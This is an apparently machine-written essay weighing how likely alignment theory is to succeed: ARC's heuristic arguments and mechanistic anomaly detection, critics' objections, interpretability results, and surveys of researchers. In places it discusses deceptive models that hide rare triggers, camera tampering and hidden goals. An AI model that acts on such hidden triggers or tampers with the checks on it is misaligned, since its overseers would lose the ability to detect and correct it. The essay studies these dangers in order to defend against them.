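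It is hard to say whether the 25% forecast came true. Nobody solved ELK in 2022, but ARC adopted a new plan that year based on heuristic arguments. Whether this counts as major progress depends on how good the plan is.

### The plan's three steps

In 2022 Christiano divided ARC's plan for solving ELK into three tasks:

1. Define exactly what counts as a heuristic argument, so that "explanation" has a precise meaning.
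2. Find explanations for the important things that a network does.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens for the reason given in the explanation.

In the diamond example, ARC would collect many cases in which the diamond really was safe and find an explanation for why the network predicts a video of a diamond. When the AI proposes a new plan, ARC would check whether the network predicts the same video for the same reason. If the network predicts it because someone will tamper with the camera, the check should raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

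Christiano expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. He thought finding explanations was the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because he knew of no simple, intuitive reason why it should be feasible.

Christiano hoped that if an explanation needs no more parameters than the network it explains, a computer could search for both side by side and find the explanation in no more time than it takes to train the network. The Game of Life, the grid of cells on which Wentworth tested his theory, shows why this is too simple. The game's rules can be stated in about 200 bits, but a regularity in how the cells behave might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano replied that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it turns up fairly often, so a computer that uses as much computation to look for patterns as to run the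 game should find it. He thought it plausible that the same holds for neural networks, so that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the network, but he had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample.

If it is false, other approaches may also struggle. Distinguishing a plan that protects the diamond from one that tampers with the camera might then be too hard for any efficient program, even one trained on perfectly labelled examples. In that case ELK would have no knowledge to elicit, because in an important sense the network would not "know" that it was tampering with the camera.

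ARC did not put numbers on the three tasks, but the structure of the plan limits the total. Write D for a good definition, E for finding explanations and C for a working check. Then

P(all three) = P(D) × P(E | D) × P(C | D and E).

Suppose the three tasks have invented odds of 70%, 30% and 60%, where 30% is the chance of finding explanations. The plan then has a 12.6% chance of working, and even certain success on the definition and the check would only raise that to 30%. The odds of finding explanations should assume a good definition, because a definition turns a vague philosophical aim into a search with a measurable goal. This is also why ARC planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its effort on finding explanations, the riskiest task, and to work on the definition at the same time.

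The check proved harder than Christiano expected. In 2026 Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues were still optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside. Outside ARC, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested practical detectors that do not depend on a finished theory. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, and the researchers thought high-stakes uses would probably need better methods.

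This is a bigger problem for ARC's 2022 plan than for its current one, which relies mainly on estimating the chance of a catastrophe and makes anomaly detection optional.

### Whether explanations exist

Both plans assume ARC's no-coincidence principle, which holds that when a computation does something very surprising, there is a structural reason for it. Winer gives the example of a reversible circuit, which shuffles its possible inputs without losing any information. A circuit on N bits has 2ᴺ possible inputs. If a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle, the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is 1 in (2ᴺ)!, which is 1 in 40,320 for three bits and about 1 in 21 trillion for four. Anyone who came across a circuit that left every input unchanged would look for a reason, and might find that its second half undoes its first half.

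Eric Neyman, another ARC researcher, has proposed a computational version of the principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that whenever a circuit has a certain very unlikely property, a short piece of advice would let a fast program distinguish it from nearly all random circuits. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists this conjecture among the programme's outputs and estimates that the programme has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. The conjecture is about circuits, not trained networks, and even a proof would show only that good advice exists, without giving ARC a way to find it.

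Mathematics supplies most of the evidence for the principle. Mathematicians have no proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they have a simple and convincing argument for expecting it. Matolcsi and his colleagues looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find an argument of this kind. The worst exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected such grids to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but ARC could find no simple reason why they should. Matolcsi thought ARC therefore had to believe that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. This single case is only weak evidence against the principle, but it is a reason not to be nearly certain of it.

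### Estimating rare outputs

A model that would misbehave only in rare circumstances may pass every test. If developers can run it on only 10,000 inputs and nothing goes wrong, they still cannot tell whether it would cause a catastrophe once in 100,000 inputs or once in a trillion. ARC hopes to tell the difference by studying the model's structure.

The Alignment Research Center tried a simple version of this in its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*. The aim was to estimate how often a language model, given a random input, would output a particular rare word or piece of a word. The model always outputs the one to which it assigns the highest probability. ARC's method drew loosely on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise. The main alternative was importance sampling,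 which searches for inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having favoured them.

Importance sampling outperformed ARC's approach. Matolcsi called this a negative result for ARC's ideas, though not a conclusive one, since these were only the first experiments. ARC's approach could still be useful later, because importance sampling has to find inputs that bring out the rare behaviour, and a deceptive model might choose triggers that are very hard to find. But the experiment did not test that case. It also involved predicting only one piece of a word, which is far simpler than predicting what a frontier model will do over hours of work with access to the internet.

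### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more precise goal, which is to learn more about a network's outputs than one could by running it on random inputs. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman wrote that ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He attributed most of it to the new goal.

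He gives an example of how structure helps. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. The conditions are independent and each holds for one output in a million, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by simply running the model would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, using about three million runs in total.

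The matching sampling principle generalises this. Let f(x) be a network's output on the input x. Averaging f over n random inputs estimates the true average with an expected squared error of Var(f)/n, where Var(f) measures how much the output varies from one input to another. Roughly, the principle holds that every network has an explanation, about as long as its list of parameters, that lets an estimator satisfy

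squared error ≤ Var(f)/n

in about the time it takes to run the network n times. As in the example of prime factors, the estimator must not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones.

This has a loophole, because the explanation could state the answer. ARC closes it by asking for one explanation that helps with a great many questions about the network, drawn at random after the explanation is written. The explanation can't list all the answers because the list would be far too long.

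No estimator can do much better than random sampling on every function, because some functions have no structure to exploit. Neyman expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained ones, which have a lot of structure. ARC's case for safety depends on this improvement on trained networks.

Developers would also need a way to find the explanation. In the version of the principle that Neyman calls "train and explain", a second program monitors the training and builds the explanation as the network learns, in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Winer thinks monitoring the training is probably necessary. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's parameters were that opaque, studying them after training would be hopeless.

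| Problem | Progress | Does the estimator need an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of directions on the correct side of several random planes | Solved in theory and practice by 2025 | No |
| Average output of a network with random parameters | Matched sampling in tests in 2025, with a proof sketch; beats it by 2026 | No |
| Average output of a very wide two-layer network with a trained second layer | Substantial progress by 2025, but no full solution | Yes |

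The plane problem shows how the method works. A random direction has an even chance of being on the correct side of any one plane, so presuming independence gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of being on the correct side of all ten. But the true chance depends on the angles between the planes. ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time and keeps an approximate description of the region that remains. The same approach works for several other problems, such as estimating how often a random set of logical conditions holds.

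For networks with random parameters, ARC's algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works forward one layer at a time. It tracks the averages, the variances and some of the more complicated correlations between units, and drops the rest. Winer calls this algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of the approach. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on it.

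These are real advances, and ARC can test them by experiment or proof. But a network with random parameters has no learned structure to explain. The two successes therefore support the claim that good estimators exist, though they are almost no evidence that anyone can find explanations for trained networks. Failure to find those explanations was the main risk in 2022 and still is.

The third problem involves training, but only in one of the network's two layers. ARC knows what information the explanation should contain and believes it could collect that information during training. The estimator then has to add up an infinite series. It can do this by brute force if the trained layer takes its inputs from an enormous number of units, but ARC was still looking for a faster way to handle more realistic sizes. A frontier model has many layers, and developers train all of them on real text instead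 of random numbers.

According to Winer, as of 2026 ARC did not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" that involved explaining learned structure. He wrote that finding good small examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi joined ARC in October 2023 and left because he became very sceptical of its plan. ARC supported him in writing up his reasons and told its blog readers about them. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with the team studying tiny networks laying bricks in Liverpool while a team in New York planned how to use heuristic arguments that nobody yet knew how to write.

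Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of American history, and nobody could find that reason by studying the network, so ARC has to take some facts about the data as given. But if ARC also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it has explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi did not see how ARC could separate the facts it can assume from the ones it has to explain.

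He also doubted that ARC could direct its effort to the right facts, a problem he called capacity allocation. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two, a program that looks for deeper explanations might use up its allotted computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before explaining why the model behaves well in tests. One defender of the plan answered that ordinary training already solves a similar problem: by reducing a language model's errors, it determines which facts the model memorises and which it derives from general rules. A sceptic replied that training only has to capture what helps the model perform, whereas ARC's method would have to reveal a hidden plan even if the plan made no difference to performance.

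Rare events raise the same difficulty about data. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only when a message is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each of these extremes occurs in two out of 10,000 messages. If they are independent, all three occur together in about eight messages in a trillion. But unkind messages may well be untrue more often than others. That correlation would come from the people who write the messages, so studying the network might not reveal it. ARC usually answered that it only needs to know as much about such correlations as the model does, but after more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what that meant.

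He also asked how ARC could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, would write at least a hundred words and end with a death threat. He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because a reply could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways.

Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but he thought the stakes were high enough that he would have stayed at ARC if he had put the chance any higher. His 0% therefore partly reflects a career decision and is not a precise estimate. He did think the research had a decent chance of producing some useful practical technique.

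### ARC's replies

An ARC researcher replied in 2025 that the best argument for the research rested on a less ambitious goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory was quite likely to be useful for something, even if ARC had to change its plans for using it. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of facts learned from data, but still thought this problem would be easier to solve once ARC had a working method for explaining networks.

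Christiano gave a bolder answer after he returned to ARC in 2026. ARC had stopped treating any fact about a pure computation as unexplainable. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out many games. Only facts about data from the outside world need to be taken as given, and ARC would prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a network's parameters. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC's preference for simple facts would rule out accepting it without an explanation.

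He also thought that ARC no longer needed to choose which behaviours to explain. ARC now wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that captures all the structure training has built into the network. The estimator would spend some of its running time on the many unimportant details, but they would not make the explanation longer.

This answers much of the objection, because ARC no longer has to draw a mysterious line between facts that need explaining and facts that do not. But ARC now has to explain entire networks, which Christiano acknowledged makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious. He expected that if ARC fails, it will probably fail to explain networks even in well-defined computational settings, where facts about the outside world play no part. That makes the plan easier to test, though no more likely to succeed.

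Matolcsi had already suggested a good test. In his last months at ARC, the team was trying to explain small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. He wrote that a method able to explain several networks doing different tasks of this kind would leave him extremely impressed and surprised, and would give him hope for the larger plan. The results on random networks do not pass this test, because those networks do not perform any task.

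### Christiano's 10%

Christiano's 2026 plan requires that networks have explanations and that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. Mathematicians have reliably explained by hand the patterns they discovered by hand, and he hopes computers can likewise explain the networks they find by training.

His overall odds of 10% cover both bets succeeding and ARC doing everything else it has to do in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he gave a 40% chance to explanations being feasible to find and 90% to the other bet. Both would then have a 36% chance of succeeding, and the rest of the work would need about a 28% chance to bring the total down to 10%. If he lowered the 40% to 15%, the rest of the work would need about a 74% chance. His words fit either case, so it is unclear from them whether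 he is more worried that the task is infeasible or that ARC will run out of time.

The estimate should change soon. In *Returning to ARC* Christiano writes that if the approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Suppose that half of all possible failures would become clear within a year. If a year then passes without one, the chance of success should rise from 10% to

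0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

If ARC is still working on random networks in mid-2027, an observer might reasonably count that as a failure, even if ARC does not.

ARC has barely begun much of the remaining work. Winer reports that it has spent very little time on learning from real-world data, although in a few months it turned this from a problem it did not know how to approach into a list of definite technical questions. It has also spent very little time lately on what a model should aim for once ARC can control it. Two candidates are deferring to the user's future judgement and following a prediction of what an idealised version of the user would want. Winer suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to do either, but he does not expect ARC to be able to test this for years.

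ARC may not have long to make its heuristic arguments work. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects that if existing methods of alignment and control break down, even a very successful effort to gain more time would add months or years, not decades. He therefore wants ARC to do much of the thinking in advance, but ARC still has to extend its methods from networks with random parameters to models with trillions of trained parameters. He also puts the overall probability of an AI takeover at roughly 20–30%, though this is not an estimate of ARC's chance of success.

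## Whether such theory can apply to real AI systems

ARC studies the networks that companies train, so its theory should apply to them if it works at all, whereas a theory of ideal agents might not. Dewey's estimate was low mainly because he worried that even a finished theory would be of little use on the systems people build, and critics of agent foundations have repeatedly raised the same worry. The argument has been called "realism about rationality" since September 2018, when Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, people do not agree on what the disagreement is about.

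### Momentum or fitness

Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists have an exact equation for momentum and can prove theorems about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's more basic traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum, and so expects to find a simple, powerful theory of it and an ideal way to make decisions. Ngo was generally optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world, but less so about intelligence, because every example of it so far, in animals, people and neural networks, is messy.

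Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this mattered less than Ngo supposed. Biologists cannot calculate an animal's fitness, yet they still need the theory of evolution. Demski worked on agent foundations because he was confused about agency, and he thought making AI safe was fairly hopeless while people were still that confused.

In 2020 Ngo narrowed his claim. He argued that a concept can be useful in ordinary cases but make no sense at the extreme. One animal can be fitter than another, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit animal would be. If perfect rationality is like perfect fitness, MIRI was wrong to start from the ideal. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that logical induction is about reasoners with limited computing power. He described the research as starting with idealised rationality and trying to make it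 more realistic.

Vanessa Kosoy thought Ngo was mostly wrong. She argued that a general theory can be simple even when every instance of it is complicated. A theory of planets, for example, could describe what kinds of continent are possible without giving a neat equation for the coastline of Africa. She also argued that the level of theory engineers need depends on the danger they face. They need mechanics if they fear that an aircraft will break up under stress, but meteorology and electromagnetism if they fear lightning. In her view, AI is dangerous for a very general reason: a system that optimizes hard for an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to defeat the measure's purpose. Engineers would therefore need the most general theory. This is a good reason to want such a theory, but whether a particular company's model has learned to cheat also depends on the details of its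 training. Kosoy agreed that people would need more detailed theories as well.

Another participant objected that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 and n^2.4 steps, but each is far more complicated than the last, and better algorithms for intelligence may also be more complicated. Kosoy answered that mathematicians could still prove how fast the best method can be, or that better methods keep getting more complicated without end. Similarly, a theory of intelligence could relate a system's capability to its complexity and computing power. That would be a real theory, but it would describe what minds can achieve, and safety depends at least as much on a particular mind's goals.

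Ngo now endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised, and thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He put no probability on either view. His reversal is some evidence that a neat theory of intelligence exists, but such a theory could still come too late or be too hard to use.

### What has to be true for theory to help

In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), Issa Rice tried to find the source of the disagreement. That work grew into his 2022 paper with David Manheim. The four kinds of help that Rice and Manheim describe depend on quite different assumptions.

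| How theory helps | What has to be true | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research clarifies something that matters for safety and does not do more to speed up AI | It could shorten the time left for alignment |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts help people align AI, even without a precise theory | Other research also clears up confusion, and vague concepts may not carry over to real systems |
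| Precise specification | A precise theory of rationality exists, and people can use it to build at least one advanced AI they understand | Good reasoning may be inherently messy, or the theory too costly to use |
| Prediction | A precise theory covers any agent, including networks that people built without it | The same as for precise specification |

Even the most modest kind of help from theory can fail. Wei Dai said he stopped working on decision theory partly because of the risk of speeding up AI.

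The last two rows differ in how many AI systems the theory must work for. Precise specification needs a theory that lets people understand and predict at least one advanced system well enough to be satisfied with it, while prediction needs a theory that does this for every system.

Supporters of this research disagree about whether it will produce a predictive theory. In the comments on Rice's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he did not expect anyone to have such a theory in the critical period when AGI is new. Wentworth replied that developing one was his main goal and that he expected the problem to be solvable. He later explained that he meant "predictive" in the sense that statistical mechanics is predictive. In principle, physicists could calculate how a gas behaves from quantum mechanics alone, but in practice they can predict little of interest without statistical mechanics. By this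 standard, a theory could succeed without predicting every action an AI will take.

Another commenter thought Rice was asking too much of the theory, because mainstream researchers will discover a great deal on their way to AGI and the theory only has to help supply whatever is still missing. By this standard it is easier for theory to be useful, but harder to say afterwards whether it "solved" alignment.

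### How far an imprecise theory reaches

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, divided MIRI's optimism into three claims: that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this would help them build AI they understand better, and that it would happen in time to affect real systems. Shah accepted the first, somewhat accepted the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the third, but he was much more pessimistic about managing without the theory, so he worked as if the third claim were true. A proponent and a critic therefore agreed that the theory would probably come too late, and working on agent foundations is weak evidence that a researcher expects it to succeed.

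Shah doubted the second claim because people build complicated things in layers, each of which lets them ignore the details of the one below. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python does not have to think about the machine code, because the sum is practically always right. A theory that is only roughly right can guide decisions about things closely related to it, but the errors accumulate as people build further layers on top. If each layer works 80% of the time, five layers all work only 33% of the time, compared with 99.5% if each layer works 99.9% of the time.

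Shah thought that MIRI's theories would always be rough and that they were at least two layers away from real AGI. The theory would have to change machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce a safe AGI. He held this view with "weak confidence" and did not give a number. He did value some conceptual work. For example, he thought it was important that people had worked out why they could not simply unplug a dangerous AI, because that insight is directly about AI safety. He was also more hopeful about Kosoy's programme than about HRAD, because he could see how Kosoy's would contribute to plans for the systems people will eventually build.

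Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, replied that people have built successfully on rough theories. He cited management advice, which makes companies in developing countries much more productive, and the founders of the United States, who drew on an incomplete theory of liberty. Shah answered that these examples were still only one layer above the theory. Filan also noted that engineers can design upper layers to tolerate faults in lower ones, which is why a computer can keep working after some of its transistors fail.

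Fault tolerance requires some idea of how large the faults will be. Manheim made a similar point in the comments on Rice's post, arguing that what matters is being able to measure how wrong a theory is. Economists know that people are not perfectly rational, but he thought they were still better off with the rational model because they can begin to estimate its errors, which they cannot do for more realistic models of behaviour. In a later paper, he and Rice instead defined a precise theory as one that people can build on for two or more levels.

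Wentworth gives a mathematical reason to care about the size of errors in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is, and let V(x) be the approximate measure that an AI maximises. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses x, which has the highest V, and the best possible outcome is y, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

If the AI's objective V is within ε of the true value in every situation, the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however powerful the AI is. The danger comes when V is a good approximation in most situations and a terrible one in a few, because a strong optimiser tends to find those few. In Wentworth's example, Soviet planners judged a nail factory by how many nails it made, so it made huge numbers of useless tacks.

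Wentworth's argument weakens Shah's objection, because a theory can be inexact as long as its errors stay small in every situation an advanced AI might reach. But nobody has bounded these errors for a theory of agents applied to a trained network, and Shah's doubt is reasonable until somebody does. In a discussion with Filan, Shah noted that even theories made for deep learning did not give tight bounds on how networks generalise, except in special cases that left out the field's main successes.

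### What researchers found inside small networks

Shah argued mostly from how engineering works, while Buck Shlegeris, who now runs the safety group Redwood Research, came to his doubts by trying to explain networks. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall a period after Shlegeris left MIRI's research behind when they thought ARC might make enough theoretical progress within a couple of months to give them a good solution to alignment, but this did not work out.

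Redwood also developed a way to score explanations of what a network is doing. The group applied it to explanations that researchers had published over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris said this shook them a little, because they had thought some of the explanations were good.

Ryan Greenblatt tried to explain how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this task because it is a fairly large part of what such a model has to get right, whereas other researchers tended to pick behaviour that looked easy to explain. He broke the model's calculation into the effects of single words, then of pairs, then of more complicated combinations, and found a very long list of small rules that added to and corrected one another. For example, the model gave a word slightly more weight if it had a capital letter. Shlegeris summed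 up the lesson as "what models are doing is cursed and complicated". Greenblatt saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model.

He did not express that verdict as a probability. Greenblatt did give a 35% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, but that figure depends on everything people might do to prevent one, so it can't be used as an estimate of the chance that theory succeeds.

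Wentworth would attribute evidence of this kind to a poor choice of units. Someone who tries to describe a network as a decision tree may find that the tree has to be enormous and conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated, but Wentworth would reply that they have not done the work of discovering the right units. He once told a professor that nobody should expect to understand evolved organisms, because they did not evolve to be understandable. Uri Alon's work on the networks through which genes regulate one another helped change his mind. Mutations create and destroy the links in these networks more or less at random, but the resulting networks do not look random at all, and people can understand much of their structure.

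Greenblatt said it was not obvious that he had used the right level of abstraction, so his result does not refute Wentworth. But any failed explanation can be blamed on using the wrong units. That objection becomes convincing only when someone explains the same behaviour with better units, and the failure of Wentworth's image editor suggests that he does not have them yet.

Greenblatt's result counts most against the hope that a short theory of rational agents will describe what a network does. It counts less against ARC's programme, because ARC allows an explanation to be about as long as the network's list of parameters. A long tail of small rules would fit in an explanation of that size, even if no person could ever read it.

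Greenblatt also still hopes for general theories. He would like a science of how models generalise, beginning with tools that predict how a new piece of training data would change a model's answers. He thinks people could also study how models make decisions without tracing every small step, just as they can learn how crows make decisions without understanding crow neurons. He expects such theories to come mainly from experiments, and thinks they might be more like psychology than mathematics.

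### What the historical examples can show

Wentworth's favourite precedent is information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. Suppose engineers worry that a secure device leaks its internal signals by radio. They redesign it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones, but a spy recovers the secret from more complicated statistical patterns. If they had made the mutual information zero, the signals would have been independent, and no spy could have learned anything from the leak. Wentworth wants definitions this robust for the concepts that matter in alignment, and thinks that only mathematical descriptions make robust engineering possible in practice.

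The usual example on the other side is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines in 1824. Kosoy also mentions buildings and cannons, which people made long before Newton. She concludes that people can often build something by trial and error, but that these cases don't show trial and error is the only way.

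Telephones and radio were already in wide use when Shannon published his theory of information in 1948, so it is not a clear case of theory coming first. Shannon proved that codes exist that can send messages over a noisy line almost without error, up to a certain rate. His theory applied very well to real systems, but engineers took 45 years, until 1993, to demonstrate practical codes that came close to that limit. This is encouraging about whether a theory can apply to real systems, but a similar delay could make agent-foundations theory too late for alignment.

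Steam engines are mostly evidence about whether people need a theory. Their builders could do without one partly because they survived to correct their mistakes. When boilers exploded and killed people, engineers built better boilers. Anyone who thinks that people will not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI can accept this history and still want the theory first.

One participant in the original debate imagined two groups of early astronomers. The first insists that planets follow a simple rule and wrongly guesses that they move in circles, while the second says nature is too complicated for simple rules. The first group's successors eventually discover how planets move. Ngo replied that the story would go differently with sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors studying what makes companies succeed. In those fields, people who run experiments may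 get further than people who write elegant equations. Both stories are plausible, but choosing between them requires deciding whether intelligence is more like planetary motion or business success, which was the original disagreement.

Examples like these can show that something is possible, but they are a poor basis for a probability because people remember successes like Shannon's and forget many failures. Estimating how often a theory arrives in time to guide a new technology would require a list of all the serious attempts, including the forgotten ones, and nobody in this debate has made one. The examples are a good reason not to put the chance that a mature theory applies at 1% or 99% on general grounds alone, but they don't help in choosing between 10% and 40%. Dewey's comparison with AIXI and Solomonoff induction involved only two theories, but it deserves more weight because they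 are much closer to HRAD than thermodynamics is.

### Shared concepts and replaceable goals

Natural abstraction is easier to test on real networks than most theories of agents, because it suggests that separately trained networks should come to represent the world in similar ways. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that they do, and increasingly so. The commentator who is sceptical of agent foundations in general, but makes an exception for natural abstraction, pointed to an experiment in which networks still resembled each other on data unlike anything in their training, which suggests that the resemblance is more than superficial.

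A second sceptic was unimpressed, because the experiment's author had posted a table of correlations without explaining the method or the data. This sceptic also divided the hope behind Wentworth's plan into three parts:

- The physical world can be summarised well by abstractions. This seemed plausible, but not necessarily more than 50% likely.
- If so, those abstractions are natural in some mathematical sense. This seemed likely.
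- An advanced AI uses them so widely that people could find its goal and replace it. The sceptic gave this an "extremely low probability".

If these words mean 45%, 80% and 1%, the plan has a 0.36% chance of getting through all three steps. If better evidence about shared representations raised the last figure to 10%, the total would rise tenfold, to 3.6%, so such evidence could matter a lot to an initial sceptic. But it bears on only part of the last step, because two networks could have very similar concepts without anyone knowing how to find or change the goals of either.

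The sceptic's historical argument is weaker. Nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, which are some of the best candidates for natural abstractions, so people did without them for about 99.8% of our species' existence. This shows that a mind can manage without a natural concept, but not that minds with the same evidence end up with different ones. A language model trained on modern textbooks has the same evidence about temperature as a physicist.

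The sceptic also complained that Wentworth's and Kosoy's theories ignore the fact that today's most powerful AI systems are language models. A defender of natural abstraction replied that people who study language models need such a theory too. If they find activity related to deception in a network, the model might be planning to deceive someone, or just thinking about someone else's deception. To tell these apart, researchers first have to know what a plan to deceive looks like inside a network. This is a good argument that the theory would be useful, but it is no evidence that anyone will find it.

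Wentworth also hopes singular learning theory can explain what training produces. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he noted that one of its central quantities improves on the Bayesian information criterion, an older formula for judging statistical models that works badly when a model has very many parameters. Singular learning theory is supposed to do best in that case, though Wentworth had not tried it enough to be sure. Because the theory describes learning systems rather than ideal agents, success with it should raise the odds for natural abstraction much more than for HRAD.

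Shah doubted that an advanced AI would contain the general-purpose search that Wentworth hopes to retarget. He argued that searching through possible plans takes far more computation than following rules of thumb, and that training strongly favours efficiency. After OpenAI released reasoning models that do better the longer they think, one reader called this argument "quite ironic in retrospect". Shah replied that thinking for longer is very different from having an explicit goal inside the network that someone could swap for another. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal, and was unsure about later superintelligence.

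The reader then pointed out that people can already give such a model a new goal by changing its instructions or the program that scores its attempts. Shah agreed, and considered it plausible that this will still be true of superintelligent systems, in which case alignment will turn out not to have been a problem. Wentworth's plan matters if training has instead given a model goals that its instructions do not change. A model's skill at pursuing the goals people give it is poor evidence about these hidden goals, because it does not show whether they would have a form that anyone could find and rewrite.

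## What surveys and prediction markets say

The people in these debates are few, and many have spent years defending a position. Surveys and prediction markets collect the views of many more people. None seems to include a question about the chance that a theory of agents will solve alignment in time, but several include questions about alignment as a whole. As with MIRI's "very unlikely", the estimated chance that the whole field succeeds is only an upper limit on the chance that theory does. Other questions are about catastrophe, and the answers limit the odds for theory much more loosely.

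### People who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or research groups at Oxford and Berkeley. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies (about 38%). Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would turn out far worse overall than it might have. In the first, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the median answer was 20%, with a mean of about 30%. In the second, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%, with a mean of about 40%.

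Bensinger suggested answering the first question by comparing the real future with one in which 10,000 top researchers work on AI safety for 200 years before AGI arrives. Two million researcher-years ought to be enough to find a useful theory of agents if one exists. The answer is therefore roughly the chance that more research is needed and would work, but people don't do it in time. One respondent answered 98%, which implies they were nearly certain that enough research would save the future and that people won't do enough. A low answer is harder to interpret, because it could mean that alignment will be easy or that no amount of research would help.

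Some respondents also doubted that developers would use the results. One gave answers of 15% and 30%, and explained that the first assumed the researchers would hand over a blueprint that the builders of AGI might ignore. If the researchers built the AGI themselves, the first answer would also rise to about 30%. This respondent therefore expected the research to lose about half of its benefit because developers might not use it.

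The median answer to the second question was 70% among the five respondents from MIRI and 26% among those who named another employer. It was also 26% among respondents from OpenAI alone. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so.

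An earlier survey shows how much the choice of respondents and wording can matter. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports 75 replies from 135 researchers contacted in August 2020, a response rate of 56%. The median chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The question included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made the answers higher than in Bensinger's survey, but the median was only a third as high. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Respondents also had to choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

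Participants in a November 2020 online poll estimated the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if alignment researchers carried on, and the chance if they all stopped work that day. One participant, who admitted answering quickly, gave 53% and 93%, which implies that the researchers would remove about 43% of the risk. Another gave 40% and 60%, which implies a reduction of a third. Both reductions cover everything the alignment community does, including persuading AI companies to take safety seriously.

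### Alignment researchers on theory

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, ran the survey that comes closest to asking about theory. It recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all through posts on two online forums, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. The survey has no response rate because the invitation was open to anyone eligible.

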